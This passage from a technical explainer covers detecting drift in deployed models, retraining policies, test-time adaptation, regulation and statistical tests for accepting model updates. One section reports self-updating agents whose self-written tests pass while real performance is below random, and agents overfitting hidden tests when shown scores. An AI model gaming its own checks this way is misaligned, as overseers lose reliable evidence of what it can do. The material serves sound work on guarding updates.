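where V is the model's performance, G the current population and M the current set of faults. Suppose the bank's model used to catch 70% of fraud. With a failed merchant join and the current mix of customers recreated on old payments, it catches 55%. With the join repaired, it catches 66%. The repair would therefore recover 11 percentage points, and the other four would need a different response.

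The researchers tested this on 12 standard datasets and on data about subscriptions, taxi trips and loans. The population changes were real, but the researchers added the faults. When values were missing, the combined method's estimates of F1 on the 12 datasets were off by an average of 2.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 4.0 for importance weighting and 4.8 for assuming no change. On the subscription data, the errors were 6.8, 9.9 and 11.2 points, respectively. For F1 on the loan data, however, assuming no change was slightly more accurate than the combined method.

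Recreating the current population also made estimates of a repair's benefit more accurate on average, for every dataset, type of fault and performance measure. For example, when the subscription data had missing values, it cut the average error for F1 from 2.4 to 1.6 points.

A 12-week example with the subscription data shows how this could guide repairs. The researchers introduced five faults, and true labels took 37 days to arrive. In week 6, a join was failing for many users, but repairing it would hardly have helped, while correcting an error in payment types would have helped most. In week 9, correcting the units of money amounts would have helped most, though a test that ignored the changed population estimated that this repair would do slight harm. In week 12, updating old activity data would have lowered F1 because the model would have missed more departing users.

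The method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of users leaving almost doubled from the week before. The fall also occurred in the data without the added faults, and its cause is unknown. The method assumes that users who match on the unaffected data behave as they did before, so it cannot detect concept shift among them. It also requires engineers to identify the faults first, and its estimates became less accurate when some went unnoticed. It doesn't cover changes in labels, which Leest and colleagues leave to future work.

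### Matching the response to the cause

| Likely cause | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline fault | Failed joins, old data or wrong units | Repair the data |
| Bad model update | The previous version does better on the same current cases | Roll back |
| Label shift | The odds of fraud change by the same factor at every score | Recalibrate |
| Covariate shift | The mix of cases has changed, but similar cases have the same outcomes as before | Reweight old training data |
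| Concept shift | Similar cases now have different outcomes | Retrain on recent labels |
| Missing variable | Errors stay high after retraining, and identical records have different outcomes | Record the missing fact |
| Unknown | Errors have risen, but labels are too few to explain why | Hand the affected cases to people |

Recalibration changes the model's probabilities but not how it ranks cases. If p is the old probability of fraud, and w_fraud and w_honest are the new frequencies of the two classes divided by the old ones, the corrected probability is

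p′ = w_fraud × p / (w_fraud × p + w_honest × (1 − p)).

When fraud doubles, w_fraud is 2 and w_honest is 0.99, so a 30% probability of fraud becomes about 46%. A bank that blocks payments at a 50% probability should now block those with an old score of about 33% or more.

Reweighting works only if the old data contain enough cases of the kind that has become common. Suppose travel payments rise from 1% to 20% of all payments. Among 100,000 old payments, the 1,000 for travel each get a weight of 20, and the rest get about 0.8. For estimating an average, the weighted sample is only as informative as about 21,500 equally weighted payments. Reweighting cannot help if the old data contain no travel payments.

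Rolling back works when the last update caused the problem, but an older version may be no better at catching a new kind of fraud. The bank can check whether rolling back would help by running both versions on the same current payments. Having people review cases limits the damage while the bank looks for the cause. If the bank knows that travel payments are affected but has only 30 labels for them, investigators can review the largest of those payments. Their verdicts can also be used as labels, provided they don't see the model's score first.

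### How far back to train

A short training window contains relevant cases but few of them. A longer one contains more cases, but some no longer reflect current conditions. The simplest example is estimating a share that is rising steadily by d per day. If the bank averages n labels a day over the last w days, its estimate lags by about dw/2. The expected squared error is roughly

(dw/2)² + v/(nw),

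where v is the variance of a single label. The error is smallest when w³ = 2v/(nd²).

Suppose the bank phones the cardholders behind 20 randomly chosen blocked payments a day, and the share of wrongful blocks is around 30%, so v is 0.21. The best window is about 28 days if the share rises by 0.1 percentage points a day, and about nine days if it rises five times as fast. In the slower case, labels that are already 45 days old would put the estimate another 4.5 percentage points behind, whatever the window. A fraud model needs more data because it has to learn far more than one average, but the same trade-off applies.

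A short window can also remove patterns that will return. If the bank trains a model in late November on the previous 90 days, the training data include no December payments. Cabrera Martin and colleagues describe catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge as a model learns from new data, as a central problem for systems that keep learning. The bank can keep a sample from each past season in its training data, or save last December's model and test it again this year. Keeping old cases is often worthwhile anyway, as it was for the ordinary forests in Gower-Winter and colleagues' comparison.

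### Retraining on a schedule or after an alarm

According to *When to retrain a machine learning model*, the conventional approach is to retrain whenever a detector finds a substantial shift. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared this approach with a fixed schedule in 3,933 simulated runs. Each system had a limited number of retrainings, and each new model took time to train and deploy. One alarm rule triggered retraining when the recent error rate passed a threshold, and another used ADWIN. The table shows accuracy on artificial data after the change, for models that stayed frozen between retrainings.

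| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The fixed schedule did best when the change was sudden or gradual. The alarm rules did better on recurring changes, but the differences were not statistically significant. The schedule also had the highest average accuracy on two real datasets, one about network attacks and the other about loans.

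The alarm rules did worse mainly because they used their retrainings badly. The error-threshold rule used 66–77% of them reacting to noise before the change occurred, while ADWIN often failed to react to gradual changes. With slower deployment, the error-threshold rule's accuracy after a sudden change rose from 49.3% to 71.7%, because the system could not start another retraining while one was under way and so had some left when the change came. An operator could get the same benefit by requiring a minimum interval between retrainings. A schedule also needs enough time between retrainings. If training and deployment take 520 steps and retraining is due every 500, the system will skip every second retraining.

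The choice hardly mattered when the model also learned from every case. All three policies then reached about 77% on the artificial data, as did a model that was never fully retrained. This result assumes true labels arrive immediately, which they don't at the bank. Dasari used only a linear model and assigned no cost to labels. The study also tested a fraud dataset, on which ADWIN used up its entire budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 settings. These alarms came from the errors of a model given very few fraud cases, a problem the bank would share.

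In *Time to Retrain?* (2024), Pham, Premkumar and colleagues measured labeling effort but did not test a fixed schedule. Their detector, CDSeer, groups recent cases by similarity and asks experts to label one case from each group. It then gives similar cases the same label and trains a second model on the labeled cases. CDSeer raises an alarm if this model and the deployed one start to disagree more often.

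On data about electricity prices, accuracy was 66.1% without retraining. Retraining after alarms raised it to 74.2% with a detector that used every label, 71.5% with one that used 49% of them, and 77.3% with CDSeer, which used 0.6%. Only 30% of CDSeer's alarms on these data matched the reference changes, which came from the detector that used every label and were imperfect. The 0.6% includes only the labels used for detection, and retraining also needs true labels, so the total number of labels would be higher.

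For the bank, these studies support retraining regularly by default and using alarms to find faults and to bring forward an update when labels confirm a new kind of fraud. Dasari suggests testing such a combination but did not test one.

### Adapting without outside evidence

Test-time adaptation avoids the cost of labels altogether. The model adjusts itself as it processes new cases, using only their inputs. A common method is to minimise entropy, which measures how uncertain a prediction is:

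H(p) = −Σ p_c × ln(p_c), summed over the possible classes c.

If a model gives two classes probabilities of 60% and 40%, the entropy is 0.67. At 90% and 10%, it is 0.33. Entropy minimisation therefore adjusts the model to make its predictions more confident. This can help when, for example, fog has made familiar objects harder to recognise, but it can also strengthen wrong predictions, as training on majority votes can. If the bank's model gave a new kind of fraud a 10% probability of being fraud, entropy minimisation would lower that probability.

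Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, tested how such adaptation performs over long periods. They built sequences of 7.5 million images in which one kind of distortion gradually replaced another, at three levels of difficulty. Their remedy, RDumb, restores the original model after every 1,000 updates. The table gives average accuracy for a standard image classifier.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
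|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Tent (basic entropy minimisation) | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| ETA (skips uncertain and repetitive cases) | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA (ETA with a penalty for moving far from the original model) | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb (ETA with regular resets) | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Press and colleagues say that a model has collapsed when it becomes less accurate than the original, unadapted model. Among the earlier methods they tested that update the model by training, only EATA avoided collapse, and it too collapsed when they used a different type of network. RDumb matched or beat every earlier method on average. Resetting sacrifices little accuracy because ETA adapts to a new distortion within about 200 updates. Resetting after anywhere from 500 to 2,000 updates gave similar accuracy on a separate set of distortions.

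Later methods have beaten regular resets in some tests, but not consistently. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) reports that its method, PeTTA, always did better than RDumb when the same conditions kept returning. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) compared the two again. With batches of 64 images, PeTTA was slightly better on one repeated set of small images, at 83.7% against 81.1%. On Press and colleagues' long sequences, PeTTA reached only 13.4%, compared with 37.0% for RDumb and 16.8% without adaptation.

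Sójka and colleagues also explain why a popular safeguard fails. In many methods, a "student" model learns from the predictions of a "teacher", whose parameters are a moving average of the student's:

new teacher = β × old teacher + (1 − β) × student.

With β at 0.999, the original model's share of the teacher falls to 37% after 1,000 updates and below 1% after 5,000. The student's errors gradually enter the teacher, which then gives the student worse labels. Freezing the teacher breaks this loop, as frozen votes did for the maths models in Shafayat and colleagues' experiments.

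Across five long tests, the best method with a frozen teacher averaged 48.8% accuracy with batches of 10 images, compared with 46.2% for RDumb. With batches of 64, RDumb led with 53.3% against 50.4%. A frozen teacher can also reduce accuracy. On one repeated set of distorted images, the teacher–student method CoTTA reached 52.8% with a moving teacher but 35.4% with a frozen one. Yet CoTTA with the moving teacher fell to 8.3% on Press and colleagues' sequences, so an operator would need to know the conditions in advance to choose well.

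Other researchers try to reset only when necessary. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) reset the model when its predictions become unusually concentrated on a few classes. They restore the layers nearest the output first, to keep some of what the model has learned. They report a 44% improvement over the previous best method on Press and colleagues' hardest sequences. In *RDumb++*, Mishra (2026) resets the model when its entropy changes sharply, and reports an average of 44.2% on the medium sequences, compared with 41.6% for RDumb. The evidence for this gain is weak, because Mishra chose the alarm threshold on the same benchmark and the paper gives inconsistent figures for the improvement.

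Almost all these tests change how images look without changing the correct answers, such as by adding fog to a photo of a dog, so they provide little evidence about concept shift. Resetting limits the damage from a model's own mistakes, but it cannot supply information that the original model lacked.

### Updates agreed in advance

A developer can also agree with a regulator on future updates before the product goes on sale. In the United States, a 2022 law allows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled software, which it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, set out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks.

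For example, the maker of software that detects tumours could plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan would state which data the maker will use, what accuracy the new version must reach and what happens if it falls short. Once the FDA approves the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without a new application for each one. The plan doesn't cover a change that gives the software a new medical purpose. The guidance is not legally binding, but a manufacturer must follow its approved plan.

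Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such loops. The article doesn't prescribe a method, such as a holdback. Under Article 43(4), changes that the developer specified in advance and that the original assessment covered don't count as substantial modifications, so they don't require a new assessment.

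An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, so it would cover a lender's default model, but it excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

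## Testing a candidate before it replaces the incumbent

An update plan agreed in advance is only as good as the test used to decide whether each new version goes live. That test must distinguish real improvements from luck, even after the system has proposed dozens of candidates.

### Comparing both versions on the same cases

The most efficient test gives the incumbent and the candidate the same recent cases and checks both against the true answers. A case that both versions get right, or both get wrong, provides no information about which is better. McNemar's test, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes as the standard way to compare classifiers on shared cases, therefore counts only the rest. Let b be the number of cases that only the candidate gets right and c the number that only the incumbent gets right. The difference is significant at the 5% level if

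(b − c)² / (b + c) > 3.84.

Suppose the incumbent is right on 90% of cases, and engineers want an 80% chance of detecting a candidate that is right on 91%. The number of shared cases they need is roughly

n = 7.85 × d / δ²,

where δ is the difference in accuracy and d is the share of cases that exactly one version gets right. The 7.85 comes from the 5% significance level and the 80% chance of detection. If d is 4%, n is about 3,100. Among those cases, the candidate alone should be right on about 78 and the incumbent alone on about 46, which gives a test value of 8.3.

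If the engineers test each version on a separate sample, they need about 13,500 cases per version, because one sample may be harder than the other. How much they save by sharing cases depends on how much the versions' errors overlap. If the errors are unrelated, d is about 17%, and the engineers need 13,500 shared cases too. Across 40 pairs of language models, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that an unpaired test needed 1.3 to 5.4 times as many cases as a paired test, with a median of 2.15. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for paired comparisons in which each language model answers every question several times.

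The bank needs even fewer true outcomes. Its model chooses between only two decisions, and when both versions make the same one, both are right or both are wrong, so the bank needs true outcomes only for payments on which they differ. Suppose they differ on 300 of 100,000 payments and the candidate is right on 200 of those, which would cut the error rate from 0.6% to 0.5%. Detecting this takes about 23,500 payments, but the versions would differ on only about 70 of them, and the bank can phone those cardholders. It still has to weight the outcomes by their cost.

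The test cases must play no part in training or choosing the candidate. An experiment in *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) shows why. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful, and the researchers replace the proof with a statistical test. They made three new versions of an image classifier, chose the best on 13,769 development images, and compared it with the incumbent on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool. The first candidate gained 11.7 percentage points on the development images and 11.9 on the fresh draws, so the system adopted it. The best of the next three gained 0.43 points on the development images. On the fresh draws, it was right where the incumbent was wrong 401 times and wrong where the incumbent was right 405 times, so the system kept the incumbent.

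### Losses that a better average can hide

Overall accuracy can rise from 90% to 91% while accuracy in a group that makes up 5% of cases falls from 90% to 80%. Engineers therefore need to compare the versions separately for each group that matters. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) note that a test can require a minimum accuracy in every subgroup. They also propose accepting an update only if it improves at least one measure and makes no other worse by more than a set margin. The bank could apply this rule to the share of fraud the model catches and the share of honest payments it lets through.

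Small groups need extra test cases. A test with 3,100 cases would include only about 155 from the group above. That is enough to detect a 10-point fall, but a three-point fall would take about 520 if only one version is correct on 6% of the group's cases. Engineers should confirm an apparent loss in one group on new cases, as they should when searching for the cause of an alarm.

They should also read the cases that the incumbent gets right and the candidate gets wrong. The earlier test had about 46 of these. If 30 involve the same type of merchant, the candidate has probably become worse at handling that type, and retraining with more examples of it may fix the problem.

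### Gains and losses in a model that has not changed

Gains and losses are harder to count when testing language models, because the same model can answer the same question differently each time. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, with no further training, twice on the same 200 maths problems, taking one answer per problem in each run. The model appeared to gain 6 problems and lose 9 between runs, although it had not changed.

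The researchers had set the model to always choose the most likely next word, which should produce the same answer each time, but the calculations depend slightly on which other requests a server is handling. In a separate test, the result changed on 8% of problems, but on only 2% when requests were sent one at a time.

Xu and colleagues measured a null for every statistic by running an untrained copy through the same evaluation as the trained models and counting its apparent gains and losses. A trained model's gains and losses are evidence of real change only if they exceed that count. The researchers also used 128 answers per problem instead of one, and counted a problem as gained or lost only if the share of correct answers rose or fell across the whole range from 41% to 59%. Under this rule, the untrained copy gained none of the 200 problems and lost one.

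A claim that training has given a model a new ability needs to be compared with a retest of the untrained model. One common method counts problems that a model failed in every attempt before training and solved at least once afterwards. But on a retest, an untrained model solved seven of 25 competition problems that it had failed in all 128 earlier attempts at each, an apparent gain of 28%. This can happen by chance: if a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average, it has a 53% chance of failing all of its first 128 attempts and a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 128.

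Each of the seven apparent gains came from a single correct answer, so requiring two successes removed them. But when the researchers compared every pair of 11 evaluations of the untrained model, the two-success rule still produced an apparent gain of 5.8% on average, so a null measured only once can also mislead. They concluded that even four evaluations would be too few for this statistic. Their final method pools all 11, which gives 1,408 attempts per problem, and tests each problem separately for a rise. It found no gains when they applied it to the untrained model.

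The other errors they describe are familiar from ordinary testing:

| Mistake | False conclusion | Check that exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off long answers at a fixed length | The most effective training method does the most damage | Recording how many answers the limit cuts off |
| Using too few problems | Two methods do equally well | Calculating the sample size first |
| Training only once | One method does less damage than another | Repeating the training at least three times |
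| Testing safety with 10 prompts | Training makes the model 10 points less likely to refuse harmful requests | Using 50 prompts |

With these checks in place, Xu and colleagues compared several ways of training Qwen3-8B. Two trained the model on its own solutions, using either those that agreed with its majority vote or those with the correct final answer. A third used the majority vote as a reward. A fourth, distillation, trained the model on correct solutions from a much larger model. The test was 60 competition problems, 22 of which the untrained model had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts.

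The model improved on 8 to 11 of those 22 problems after distillation, depending on the run, and on zero to two after each form of self-training. One form of self-training used the true answers to select solutions, as distillation did, and still led to improvement on only two. When a model trains on its own solutions, using the true answers to choose which ones to keep doesn't add solutions that the model almost never writes.

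Across all runs, distillation improved results on five of the ten problems that the untrained model had never solved, and self-training improved results on two, a difference that could easily be chance. The study also covers only one family of models and three short rounds of training.

Self-training also made models fail problems they had previously solved. Of 1,163 problems of intermediate difficulty, the model trained on its own correct solutions lost 106, although its average accuracy on the set rose by 5.6 points. The model trained on majority votes lost 88, while an untrained model typically appeared to lose eight. The researchers chose these problems to make losses easy to see, so the figures do not measure how much a model would lose on ordinary work.

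### A sealed test for agents that write their own tests

A self-updating agent may write the tests that decide whether its next version goes live. Guo and colleagues, whose bound on self-judged updates appeared earlier, studied how such agents perform and whether a sealed test helps. Language-model agents wrote programs to play Atari games, and in each of ten rounds an agent could rewrite both its program and its tests. The researchers measured the program's real score in games the agent never saw, and they never used that score to accept or reject an update. Some of these games responded differently to the program's actions, for example by sometimes repeating the previous action.

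Without protection, the agents' own tests were almost useless as a measure of performance. Seven models played five games each. All 35 final programs passed the agents' own tests with a score of at least 0.70 out of 1, yet 15 played worse than random. Six of those 15 were on Pong, where random play is already almost the worst possible, but the other nine were on other games.

The sealed test, which Guo and colleagues call SEAL, works as follows:

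1. **Propose.** The agent submits a new program and new tests.
2. **Compare.** A separate system runs the incumbent and the candidate on a fixed set of hidden games, which differ from those used for training and for the final measurement.
3. **Decide.** If the incumbent scores b and the candidate c, the system accepts the candidate when c ≥ b − max(δ_min, ρ|b|).
4. **Report.** The agent learns only whether the system accepted its update. After a rejection, the previous program and the previous tests both stay in place.

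The settings δ_min and ρ determine how much worse than the incumbent a candidate may score and still replace it, to allow for chance differences in the scores. If δ_min is 1 and ρ is 10%, any candidate that scores at least 18 can replace an incumbent that scores 20. These numbers are illustrative, because the paper's main text does not give the values used.

The researchers compared this with four alternatives on Breakout, a game in which random play scores 1.7 and a human 30.5. The first let the agent make its tests stricter but not looser, and the second required each candidate to beat a trivial program. The third relied on the agent's own tests and kept the old version if a candidate failed them. The fourth used the sealed test but showed the agent the scores. The table gives the average real score over three runs, and the number after ± is half the difference between the best and worst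 runs.

| Model | No protection | Stricter tests only | Beat a trivial program | Own tests decide | Sealed test | Sealed test, scores shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 4.5 ± 3.1 | 3.0 ± 2.2 | 6.8 ± 2.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 8.4 ± 1.4 | 8.1 ± 1.4 | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 28.0 ± 1.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 2.4 ± 3.6 | 3.9 ± 1.9 | 12.8 ± 9.4 | 13.5 ± 8.9 | 11.4 ± 10.1 |
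| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 9.3 ± 2.1 | 8.5 ± 6.1 | 7.6 ± 3.4 | 35.1 ± 26.0 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | 11.7 ± 3.2 | 7.9 ± 1.4 | Ran out of time | 20.9 ± 9.6 | 17.5 ± 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 5.4 ± 3.1 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |

GPT-5.5 scored a perfect 1.00 on its own tests both with no protection and with the sealed test, although its real score was twice as high with the sealed test. All six models had a higher average real score with the sealed test than with no protection. But three runs are very few, and the results varied widely. GPT-5.5's three runs with the sealed test covered a range of 15 points, about twice the difference between its two averages.

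These comparisons did not give every method the same number of proposals. When Guo and colleagues equalised the number in a smaller trial with four models, the average real score was 7.7 without protection, 13.9 when the agent's own tests decided whether to accept a candidate, and 15.4 when the sealed test decided. Most of the improvement therefore came from keeping the old version when a candidate failed, and the sealed test added only 1.5 points. For DeepSeek, the agent's own tests did slightly better than the sealed test.

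On three other games, final scores were higher with the sealed test in nine of 12 comparisons, the same in two and lower in one. The test did more to prevent losses than to produce new ability. Two models stayed at the minimum score on Pong with or without it.

In one long run, the system accepted two early versions and then used the hidden games to reject 19 weaker candidates in a row. But the second version it accepted was worse than the first. The hidden score had risen from 12.7 to 14.2 while the real score had fallen from 17.6 to 13.8, because the hidden games were only a sample.

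*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic test can accept every improvement and reject everything else if a candidate can be any program. The proof uses a candidate that runs the test on itself, then performs badly if the test would accept it and well if the test would reject it, so either verdict is wrong. The proof doesn't show how often real systems produce such a candidate. If the test covers a limited number of candidates for a limited time, it can reliably find improvements within those limits. But the paper also constructs a series of updates that each raise the score on the limited test and lower the true score.

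The bank could have a similar problem if its test counted only disputes filed within 20 days. An update might catch 10 more frauds that customers dispute within that time but miss 20 more that they notice later. Each such update would score higher on the test even though it increased the bank's losses.

### How a test set wears out

In Guo and colleagues' experiment, showing the agent its hidden scores lowered the average for five of the six models and left the sixth unchanged. The agent learns something about the test cases from each score, and over many rounds it can fit its program to those cases.

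*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates the problem with a trick that requires no knowledge of the task. In many machine-learning competitions, contestants submit answers for hidden cases and receive a score. Suppose there are 4,000 yes-or-no cases. A contestant submits 1,000 lists of random guesses, keeps those that score above 50% and combines them by majority vote. The combined list should score about 61% on the hidden cases, but it is no better than guessing on any others. Each kept list happened to match the hidden answers slightly better than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. An updating system can do something similar unintentionally if it tries many changes and keeps whatever scores higher.

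Blum and Hardt's solution, the Ladder, limits what contestants can learn from scores by publishing a new one only if the candidate beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best score. If the best score so far is 90% and the margin is one point, a candidate that scores 90.6% gets back "90%". The contestant cannot tell this candidate from one that scored 70%, and so cannot build on small gains that came from luck.

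The guarantee relies on accuracy being able to rise by a full percentage point at most about 100 times. Every other submission returns a score the contestant already knows. For k submissions and n test cases, the error in the best published score is at most of order (log k / n)^(1/3). With exact scores, the error can grow as √(k/n). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies √(k/n) by 10 but (log k / n)^(1/3) by only about 1.3.

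The margin is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets it from the data. This version requires the average improvement on shared cases to exceed one standard error. They describe this threshold as a practical guide, because the usual significance levels do not hold when contestants adapt to earlier scores.

Reusing a test set does not always cause visible harm. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a real competition about photo quality, the rankings hardly changed, because the contestants had not overfitted much. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who use a test only to check for a clear improvement are already following something like the Ladder.

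The protection weakens if one developer controls several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that, under the Ladder, the number of test cases needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A company that runs 20 updating agents against one test set has a similar problem if the agents share what they learn.

Guo and colleagues' sealed test reveals less information per round than the Ladder because it never discloses a score. However, the Ladder's guarantee doesn't apply to the sealed test. The Ladder's best score can only improve, which limits how often it changes, whereas the sealed test can accept any number of slightly worse candidates.

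New payments settle every day, so the bank has a simpler option. It can use each batch of test payments for one decision, then move that batch to the training data and test the next candidate on a newer batch, which also keeps the test current.

### Small losses that add up

Most acceptance rules allow a candidate to be slightly worse than the incumbent, because an equally good version will often score lower by chance. If the allowance is one percentage point and each new version becomes the standard for the next, ten accepted losses of one point lower accuracy from 90% to 80% without any step breaking the rule. Drug researchers call this bio-creep when it happens across trials that compare each new drug with the last one approved.

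Feng and colleagues simulated the problem for medical software. Their rule allowed a new model to lose up to five points on either sensitivity (the share of positive cases it detects) or specificity if the other improved. Each proposed model was 2.5 points worse than the current one on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other. The weaker measure alternated, so successive approvals lowered both. When the rule compared each candidate only with the last approved version, sensitivity fell from about 79% to 72% over about nine approved updates. When it always compared candidates with the original model, sensitivity stayed at about 78%.

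Guo and colleagues' sealed test has the same weakness in principle, because it compares each candidate only with the incumbent and allows some loss. With an allowance of 5%, ten accepted losses in a row could take a score from 20 to about 12. Their results do not show this happening on average. In the trial with equal numbers of proposals, final scores were only 0.4 points below each run's best. But those runs were short, and a system that updates itself daily could make ten such changes in two weeks.

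The remedy is to also compare the candidate with a fixed reference version. If no candidate may score more than one point below the reference, the first loss of one point can pass but the second cannot. But the reference has to move up when the system improves. In another of Feng and colleagues' simulations, the proposed models first improved greatly, then alternately worsened and improved. The rule that used the original model as its reference ended at 74.9% sensitivity, compared with 80.1% for the rule that used the last approved version. The original model was so poor that even a large decline from the best version passed.

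Feng and colleagues therefore recommend comparing each candidate with every version approved so far. In the same simulation, this approach ended at 79.9%, and it also prevented the gradual decline in the first simulation. An alternative that needs fewer comparisons is to keep the best approved version as the reference and replace it only when a candidate proves clearly better.

If conditions change, the bank has to rerun the reference version on the same current payments as the candidate. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the usual statistical protections against bio-creep assume that the data distribution stays the same. Feng and colleagues simulated models whose ranking kept changing, so that a candidate could look better one month and be worse the next. In that simulation, their careful approval rule averaged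 about 69% sensitivity, while never updating the model would have given 71%. This is a reason for the bank to test candidates on payments from last December as well as on recent ones.

### Limiting mistakes over many updates

Even a strict test accepts some bad candidates by chance. If each test has a 5% chance of accepting a candidate that is no better, the chance of accepting at least one of 20 such candidates is 64%. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) sets two conditions for an endless series of updates. The probabilities of accepting an unsafe change must add up to a finite total, or unsafe changes accumulate. For improvement to continue, the sum of the probabilities of accepting a good change must grow without limit.

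Wu and colleagues meet the first condition by setting an error budget for the whole series. With a total budget of 5%, test number k can use a significance level of

α_k = 5% / (k(k + 1)).

The first test gets a significance level of 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. The levels never add up to more than 5%, however many tests are run. The system has to freeze the candidate and record the test's level before it sees any results, and a failed test still counts toward the 5%. The candidate must not be able to change the test, its data or the record of levels used.

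The drawback is that later candidates need more evidence. In the earlier example of a rise from 90% to 91%, the first candidate needs about 3,100 shared cases and the tenth about 6,900. Wu and colleagues also prove that if there is a limit on how strongly any one test can favour a candidate, the expected number of accepted updates is finite. Feng and colleagues suggest combining automatic approval with a thorough review by human experts every couple of years.

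Wu and colleagues' experiments give mixed support for such a budget. In one simulation, a system that adopted candidates after a quick check on eight cases made at least one false step in 76.5% of runs. With full tests and an error budget, it made none in 2,000 runs but needed about nine times as many evaluations. An ordinary 5% test for each candidate did equally well with fewer evaluations.

In four other simulations, the budget cut the share of runs with a false step from 3–4% to about 0.2%. Nearly all the false steps it prevented would have had no effect, and it also rejected a greater number of useful changes. A shared budget therefore makes most sense for a system that tests very many candidates, or where a single bad update could do serious damage.

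### Running the candidate in the background

A candidate that passes these tests may still fail in live use. In a shadow run, it receives every live case and the system records its output, but the incumbent makes all the decisions. Even without true outcomes, engineers can see within hours whether the candidate crashes, responds too slowly or misreads a field in the live data. They can also see whether it would have blocked, say, 3,000 payments that day when the incumbent blocked 1,000.

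A shadow run also provides the shared cases for a paired comparison. Each day, the bank can phone cardholders about a random sample of the payments on which the two versions disagree, including those that only the incumbent blocked.

A shadow run cannot show how people respond to the candidate's decisions. People do not complain about blocks that were never applied, and criminals do not change their methods to avoid them. If a lender runs a new default model in the background, borrowers still pay the interest rate set by the old model, which affects whether they default.

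### Releasing it to a few customers

A limited release lets the candidate make real decisions for a small random group. The bank could give it 5% of customers, who make about 5,000 payments a day. The bank should assign customers rather than individual payments, because otherwise a customer who retries a blocked payment may reach the other version. The release can reveal wrongful blocks that lead to complaints, new decisions that staff cannot explain, and fraud among payments that the candidate allows but the incumbent would have blocked.

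The main benefit of releasing the candidate to only 5% of customers is that it limits the damage while the bank waits for outcomes. Suppose the candidate misses 450 frauds in every 100,000 payments and the incumbent misses 300. After ten days, the candidate's 50,000 payments should include about 225 missed frauds, compared with 150 for the incumbent on the same number of payments. This difference is too large to be chance, but the bank will not see it until the last disputes settle 45 days later. Over those 55 days, the 5% release would let through about 410 additional frauds, while a full release would let through about 8,250.

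The two versions now decide different payments, so the bank loses much of the advantage of paired testing and needs more cases to detect small differences. Rare failures are also easy to miss. A fault that affects one payment in a million would appear about once in 200 days. Criminals may also overlook a weakness while only 5% of customers have the new version, then find it once every customer does. Expanding the release in stages, as many of the engineers Shankar and colleagues interviewed did, gives the bank a chance to spot such attacks before they affect everyone.

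### Deciding when to stop

The bank should write down its stopping rules before the trial begins. As with drift alarms, an ordinary significance test misleads if staff repeat it every day. Testing only once, after a fixed number of cases, avoids this, but it can prolong the trial of a candidate that is obviously better or worse.

Wu and colleagues describe a test that allows a decision at any time. Like the WATCH monitor, it tracks an imaginary bet, with a stake that starts at €1. For each payment on which the versions disagree, the bank multiplies the stake by 1.2 if the candidate was right and by 0.8 if the incumbent was. If the candidate is no better, the chance that the stake ever reaches €40 is at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The bank can therefore accept the candidate as soon as the stake reaches €40. If the candidate is right in two-thirds of disagreements, this takes about 78 of them, or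 four days at 20 phone calls a day.

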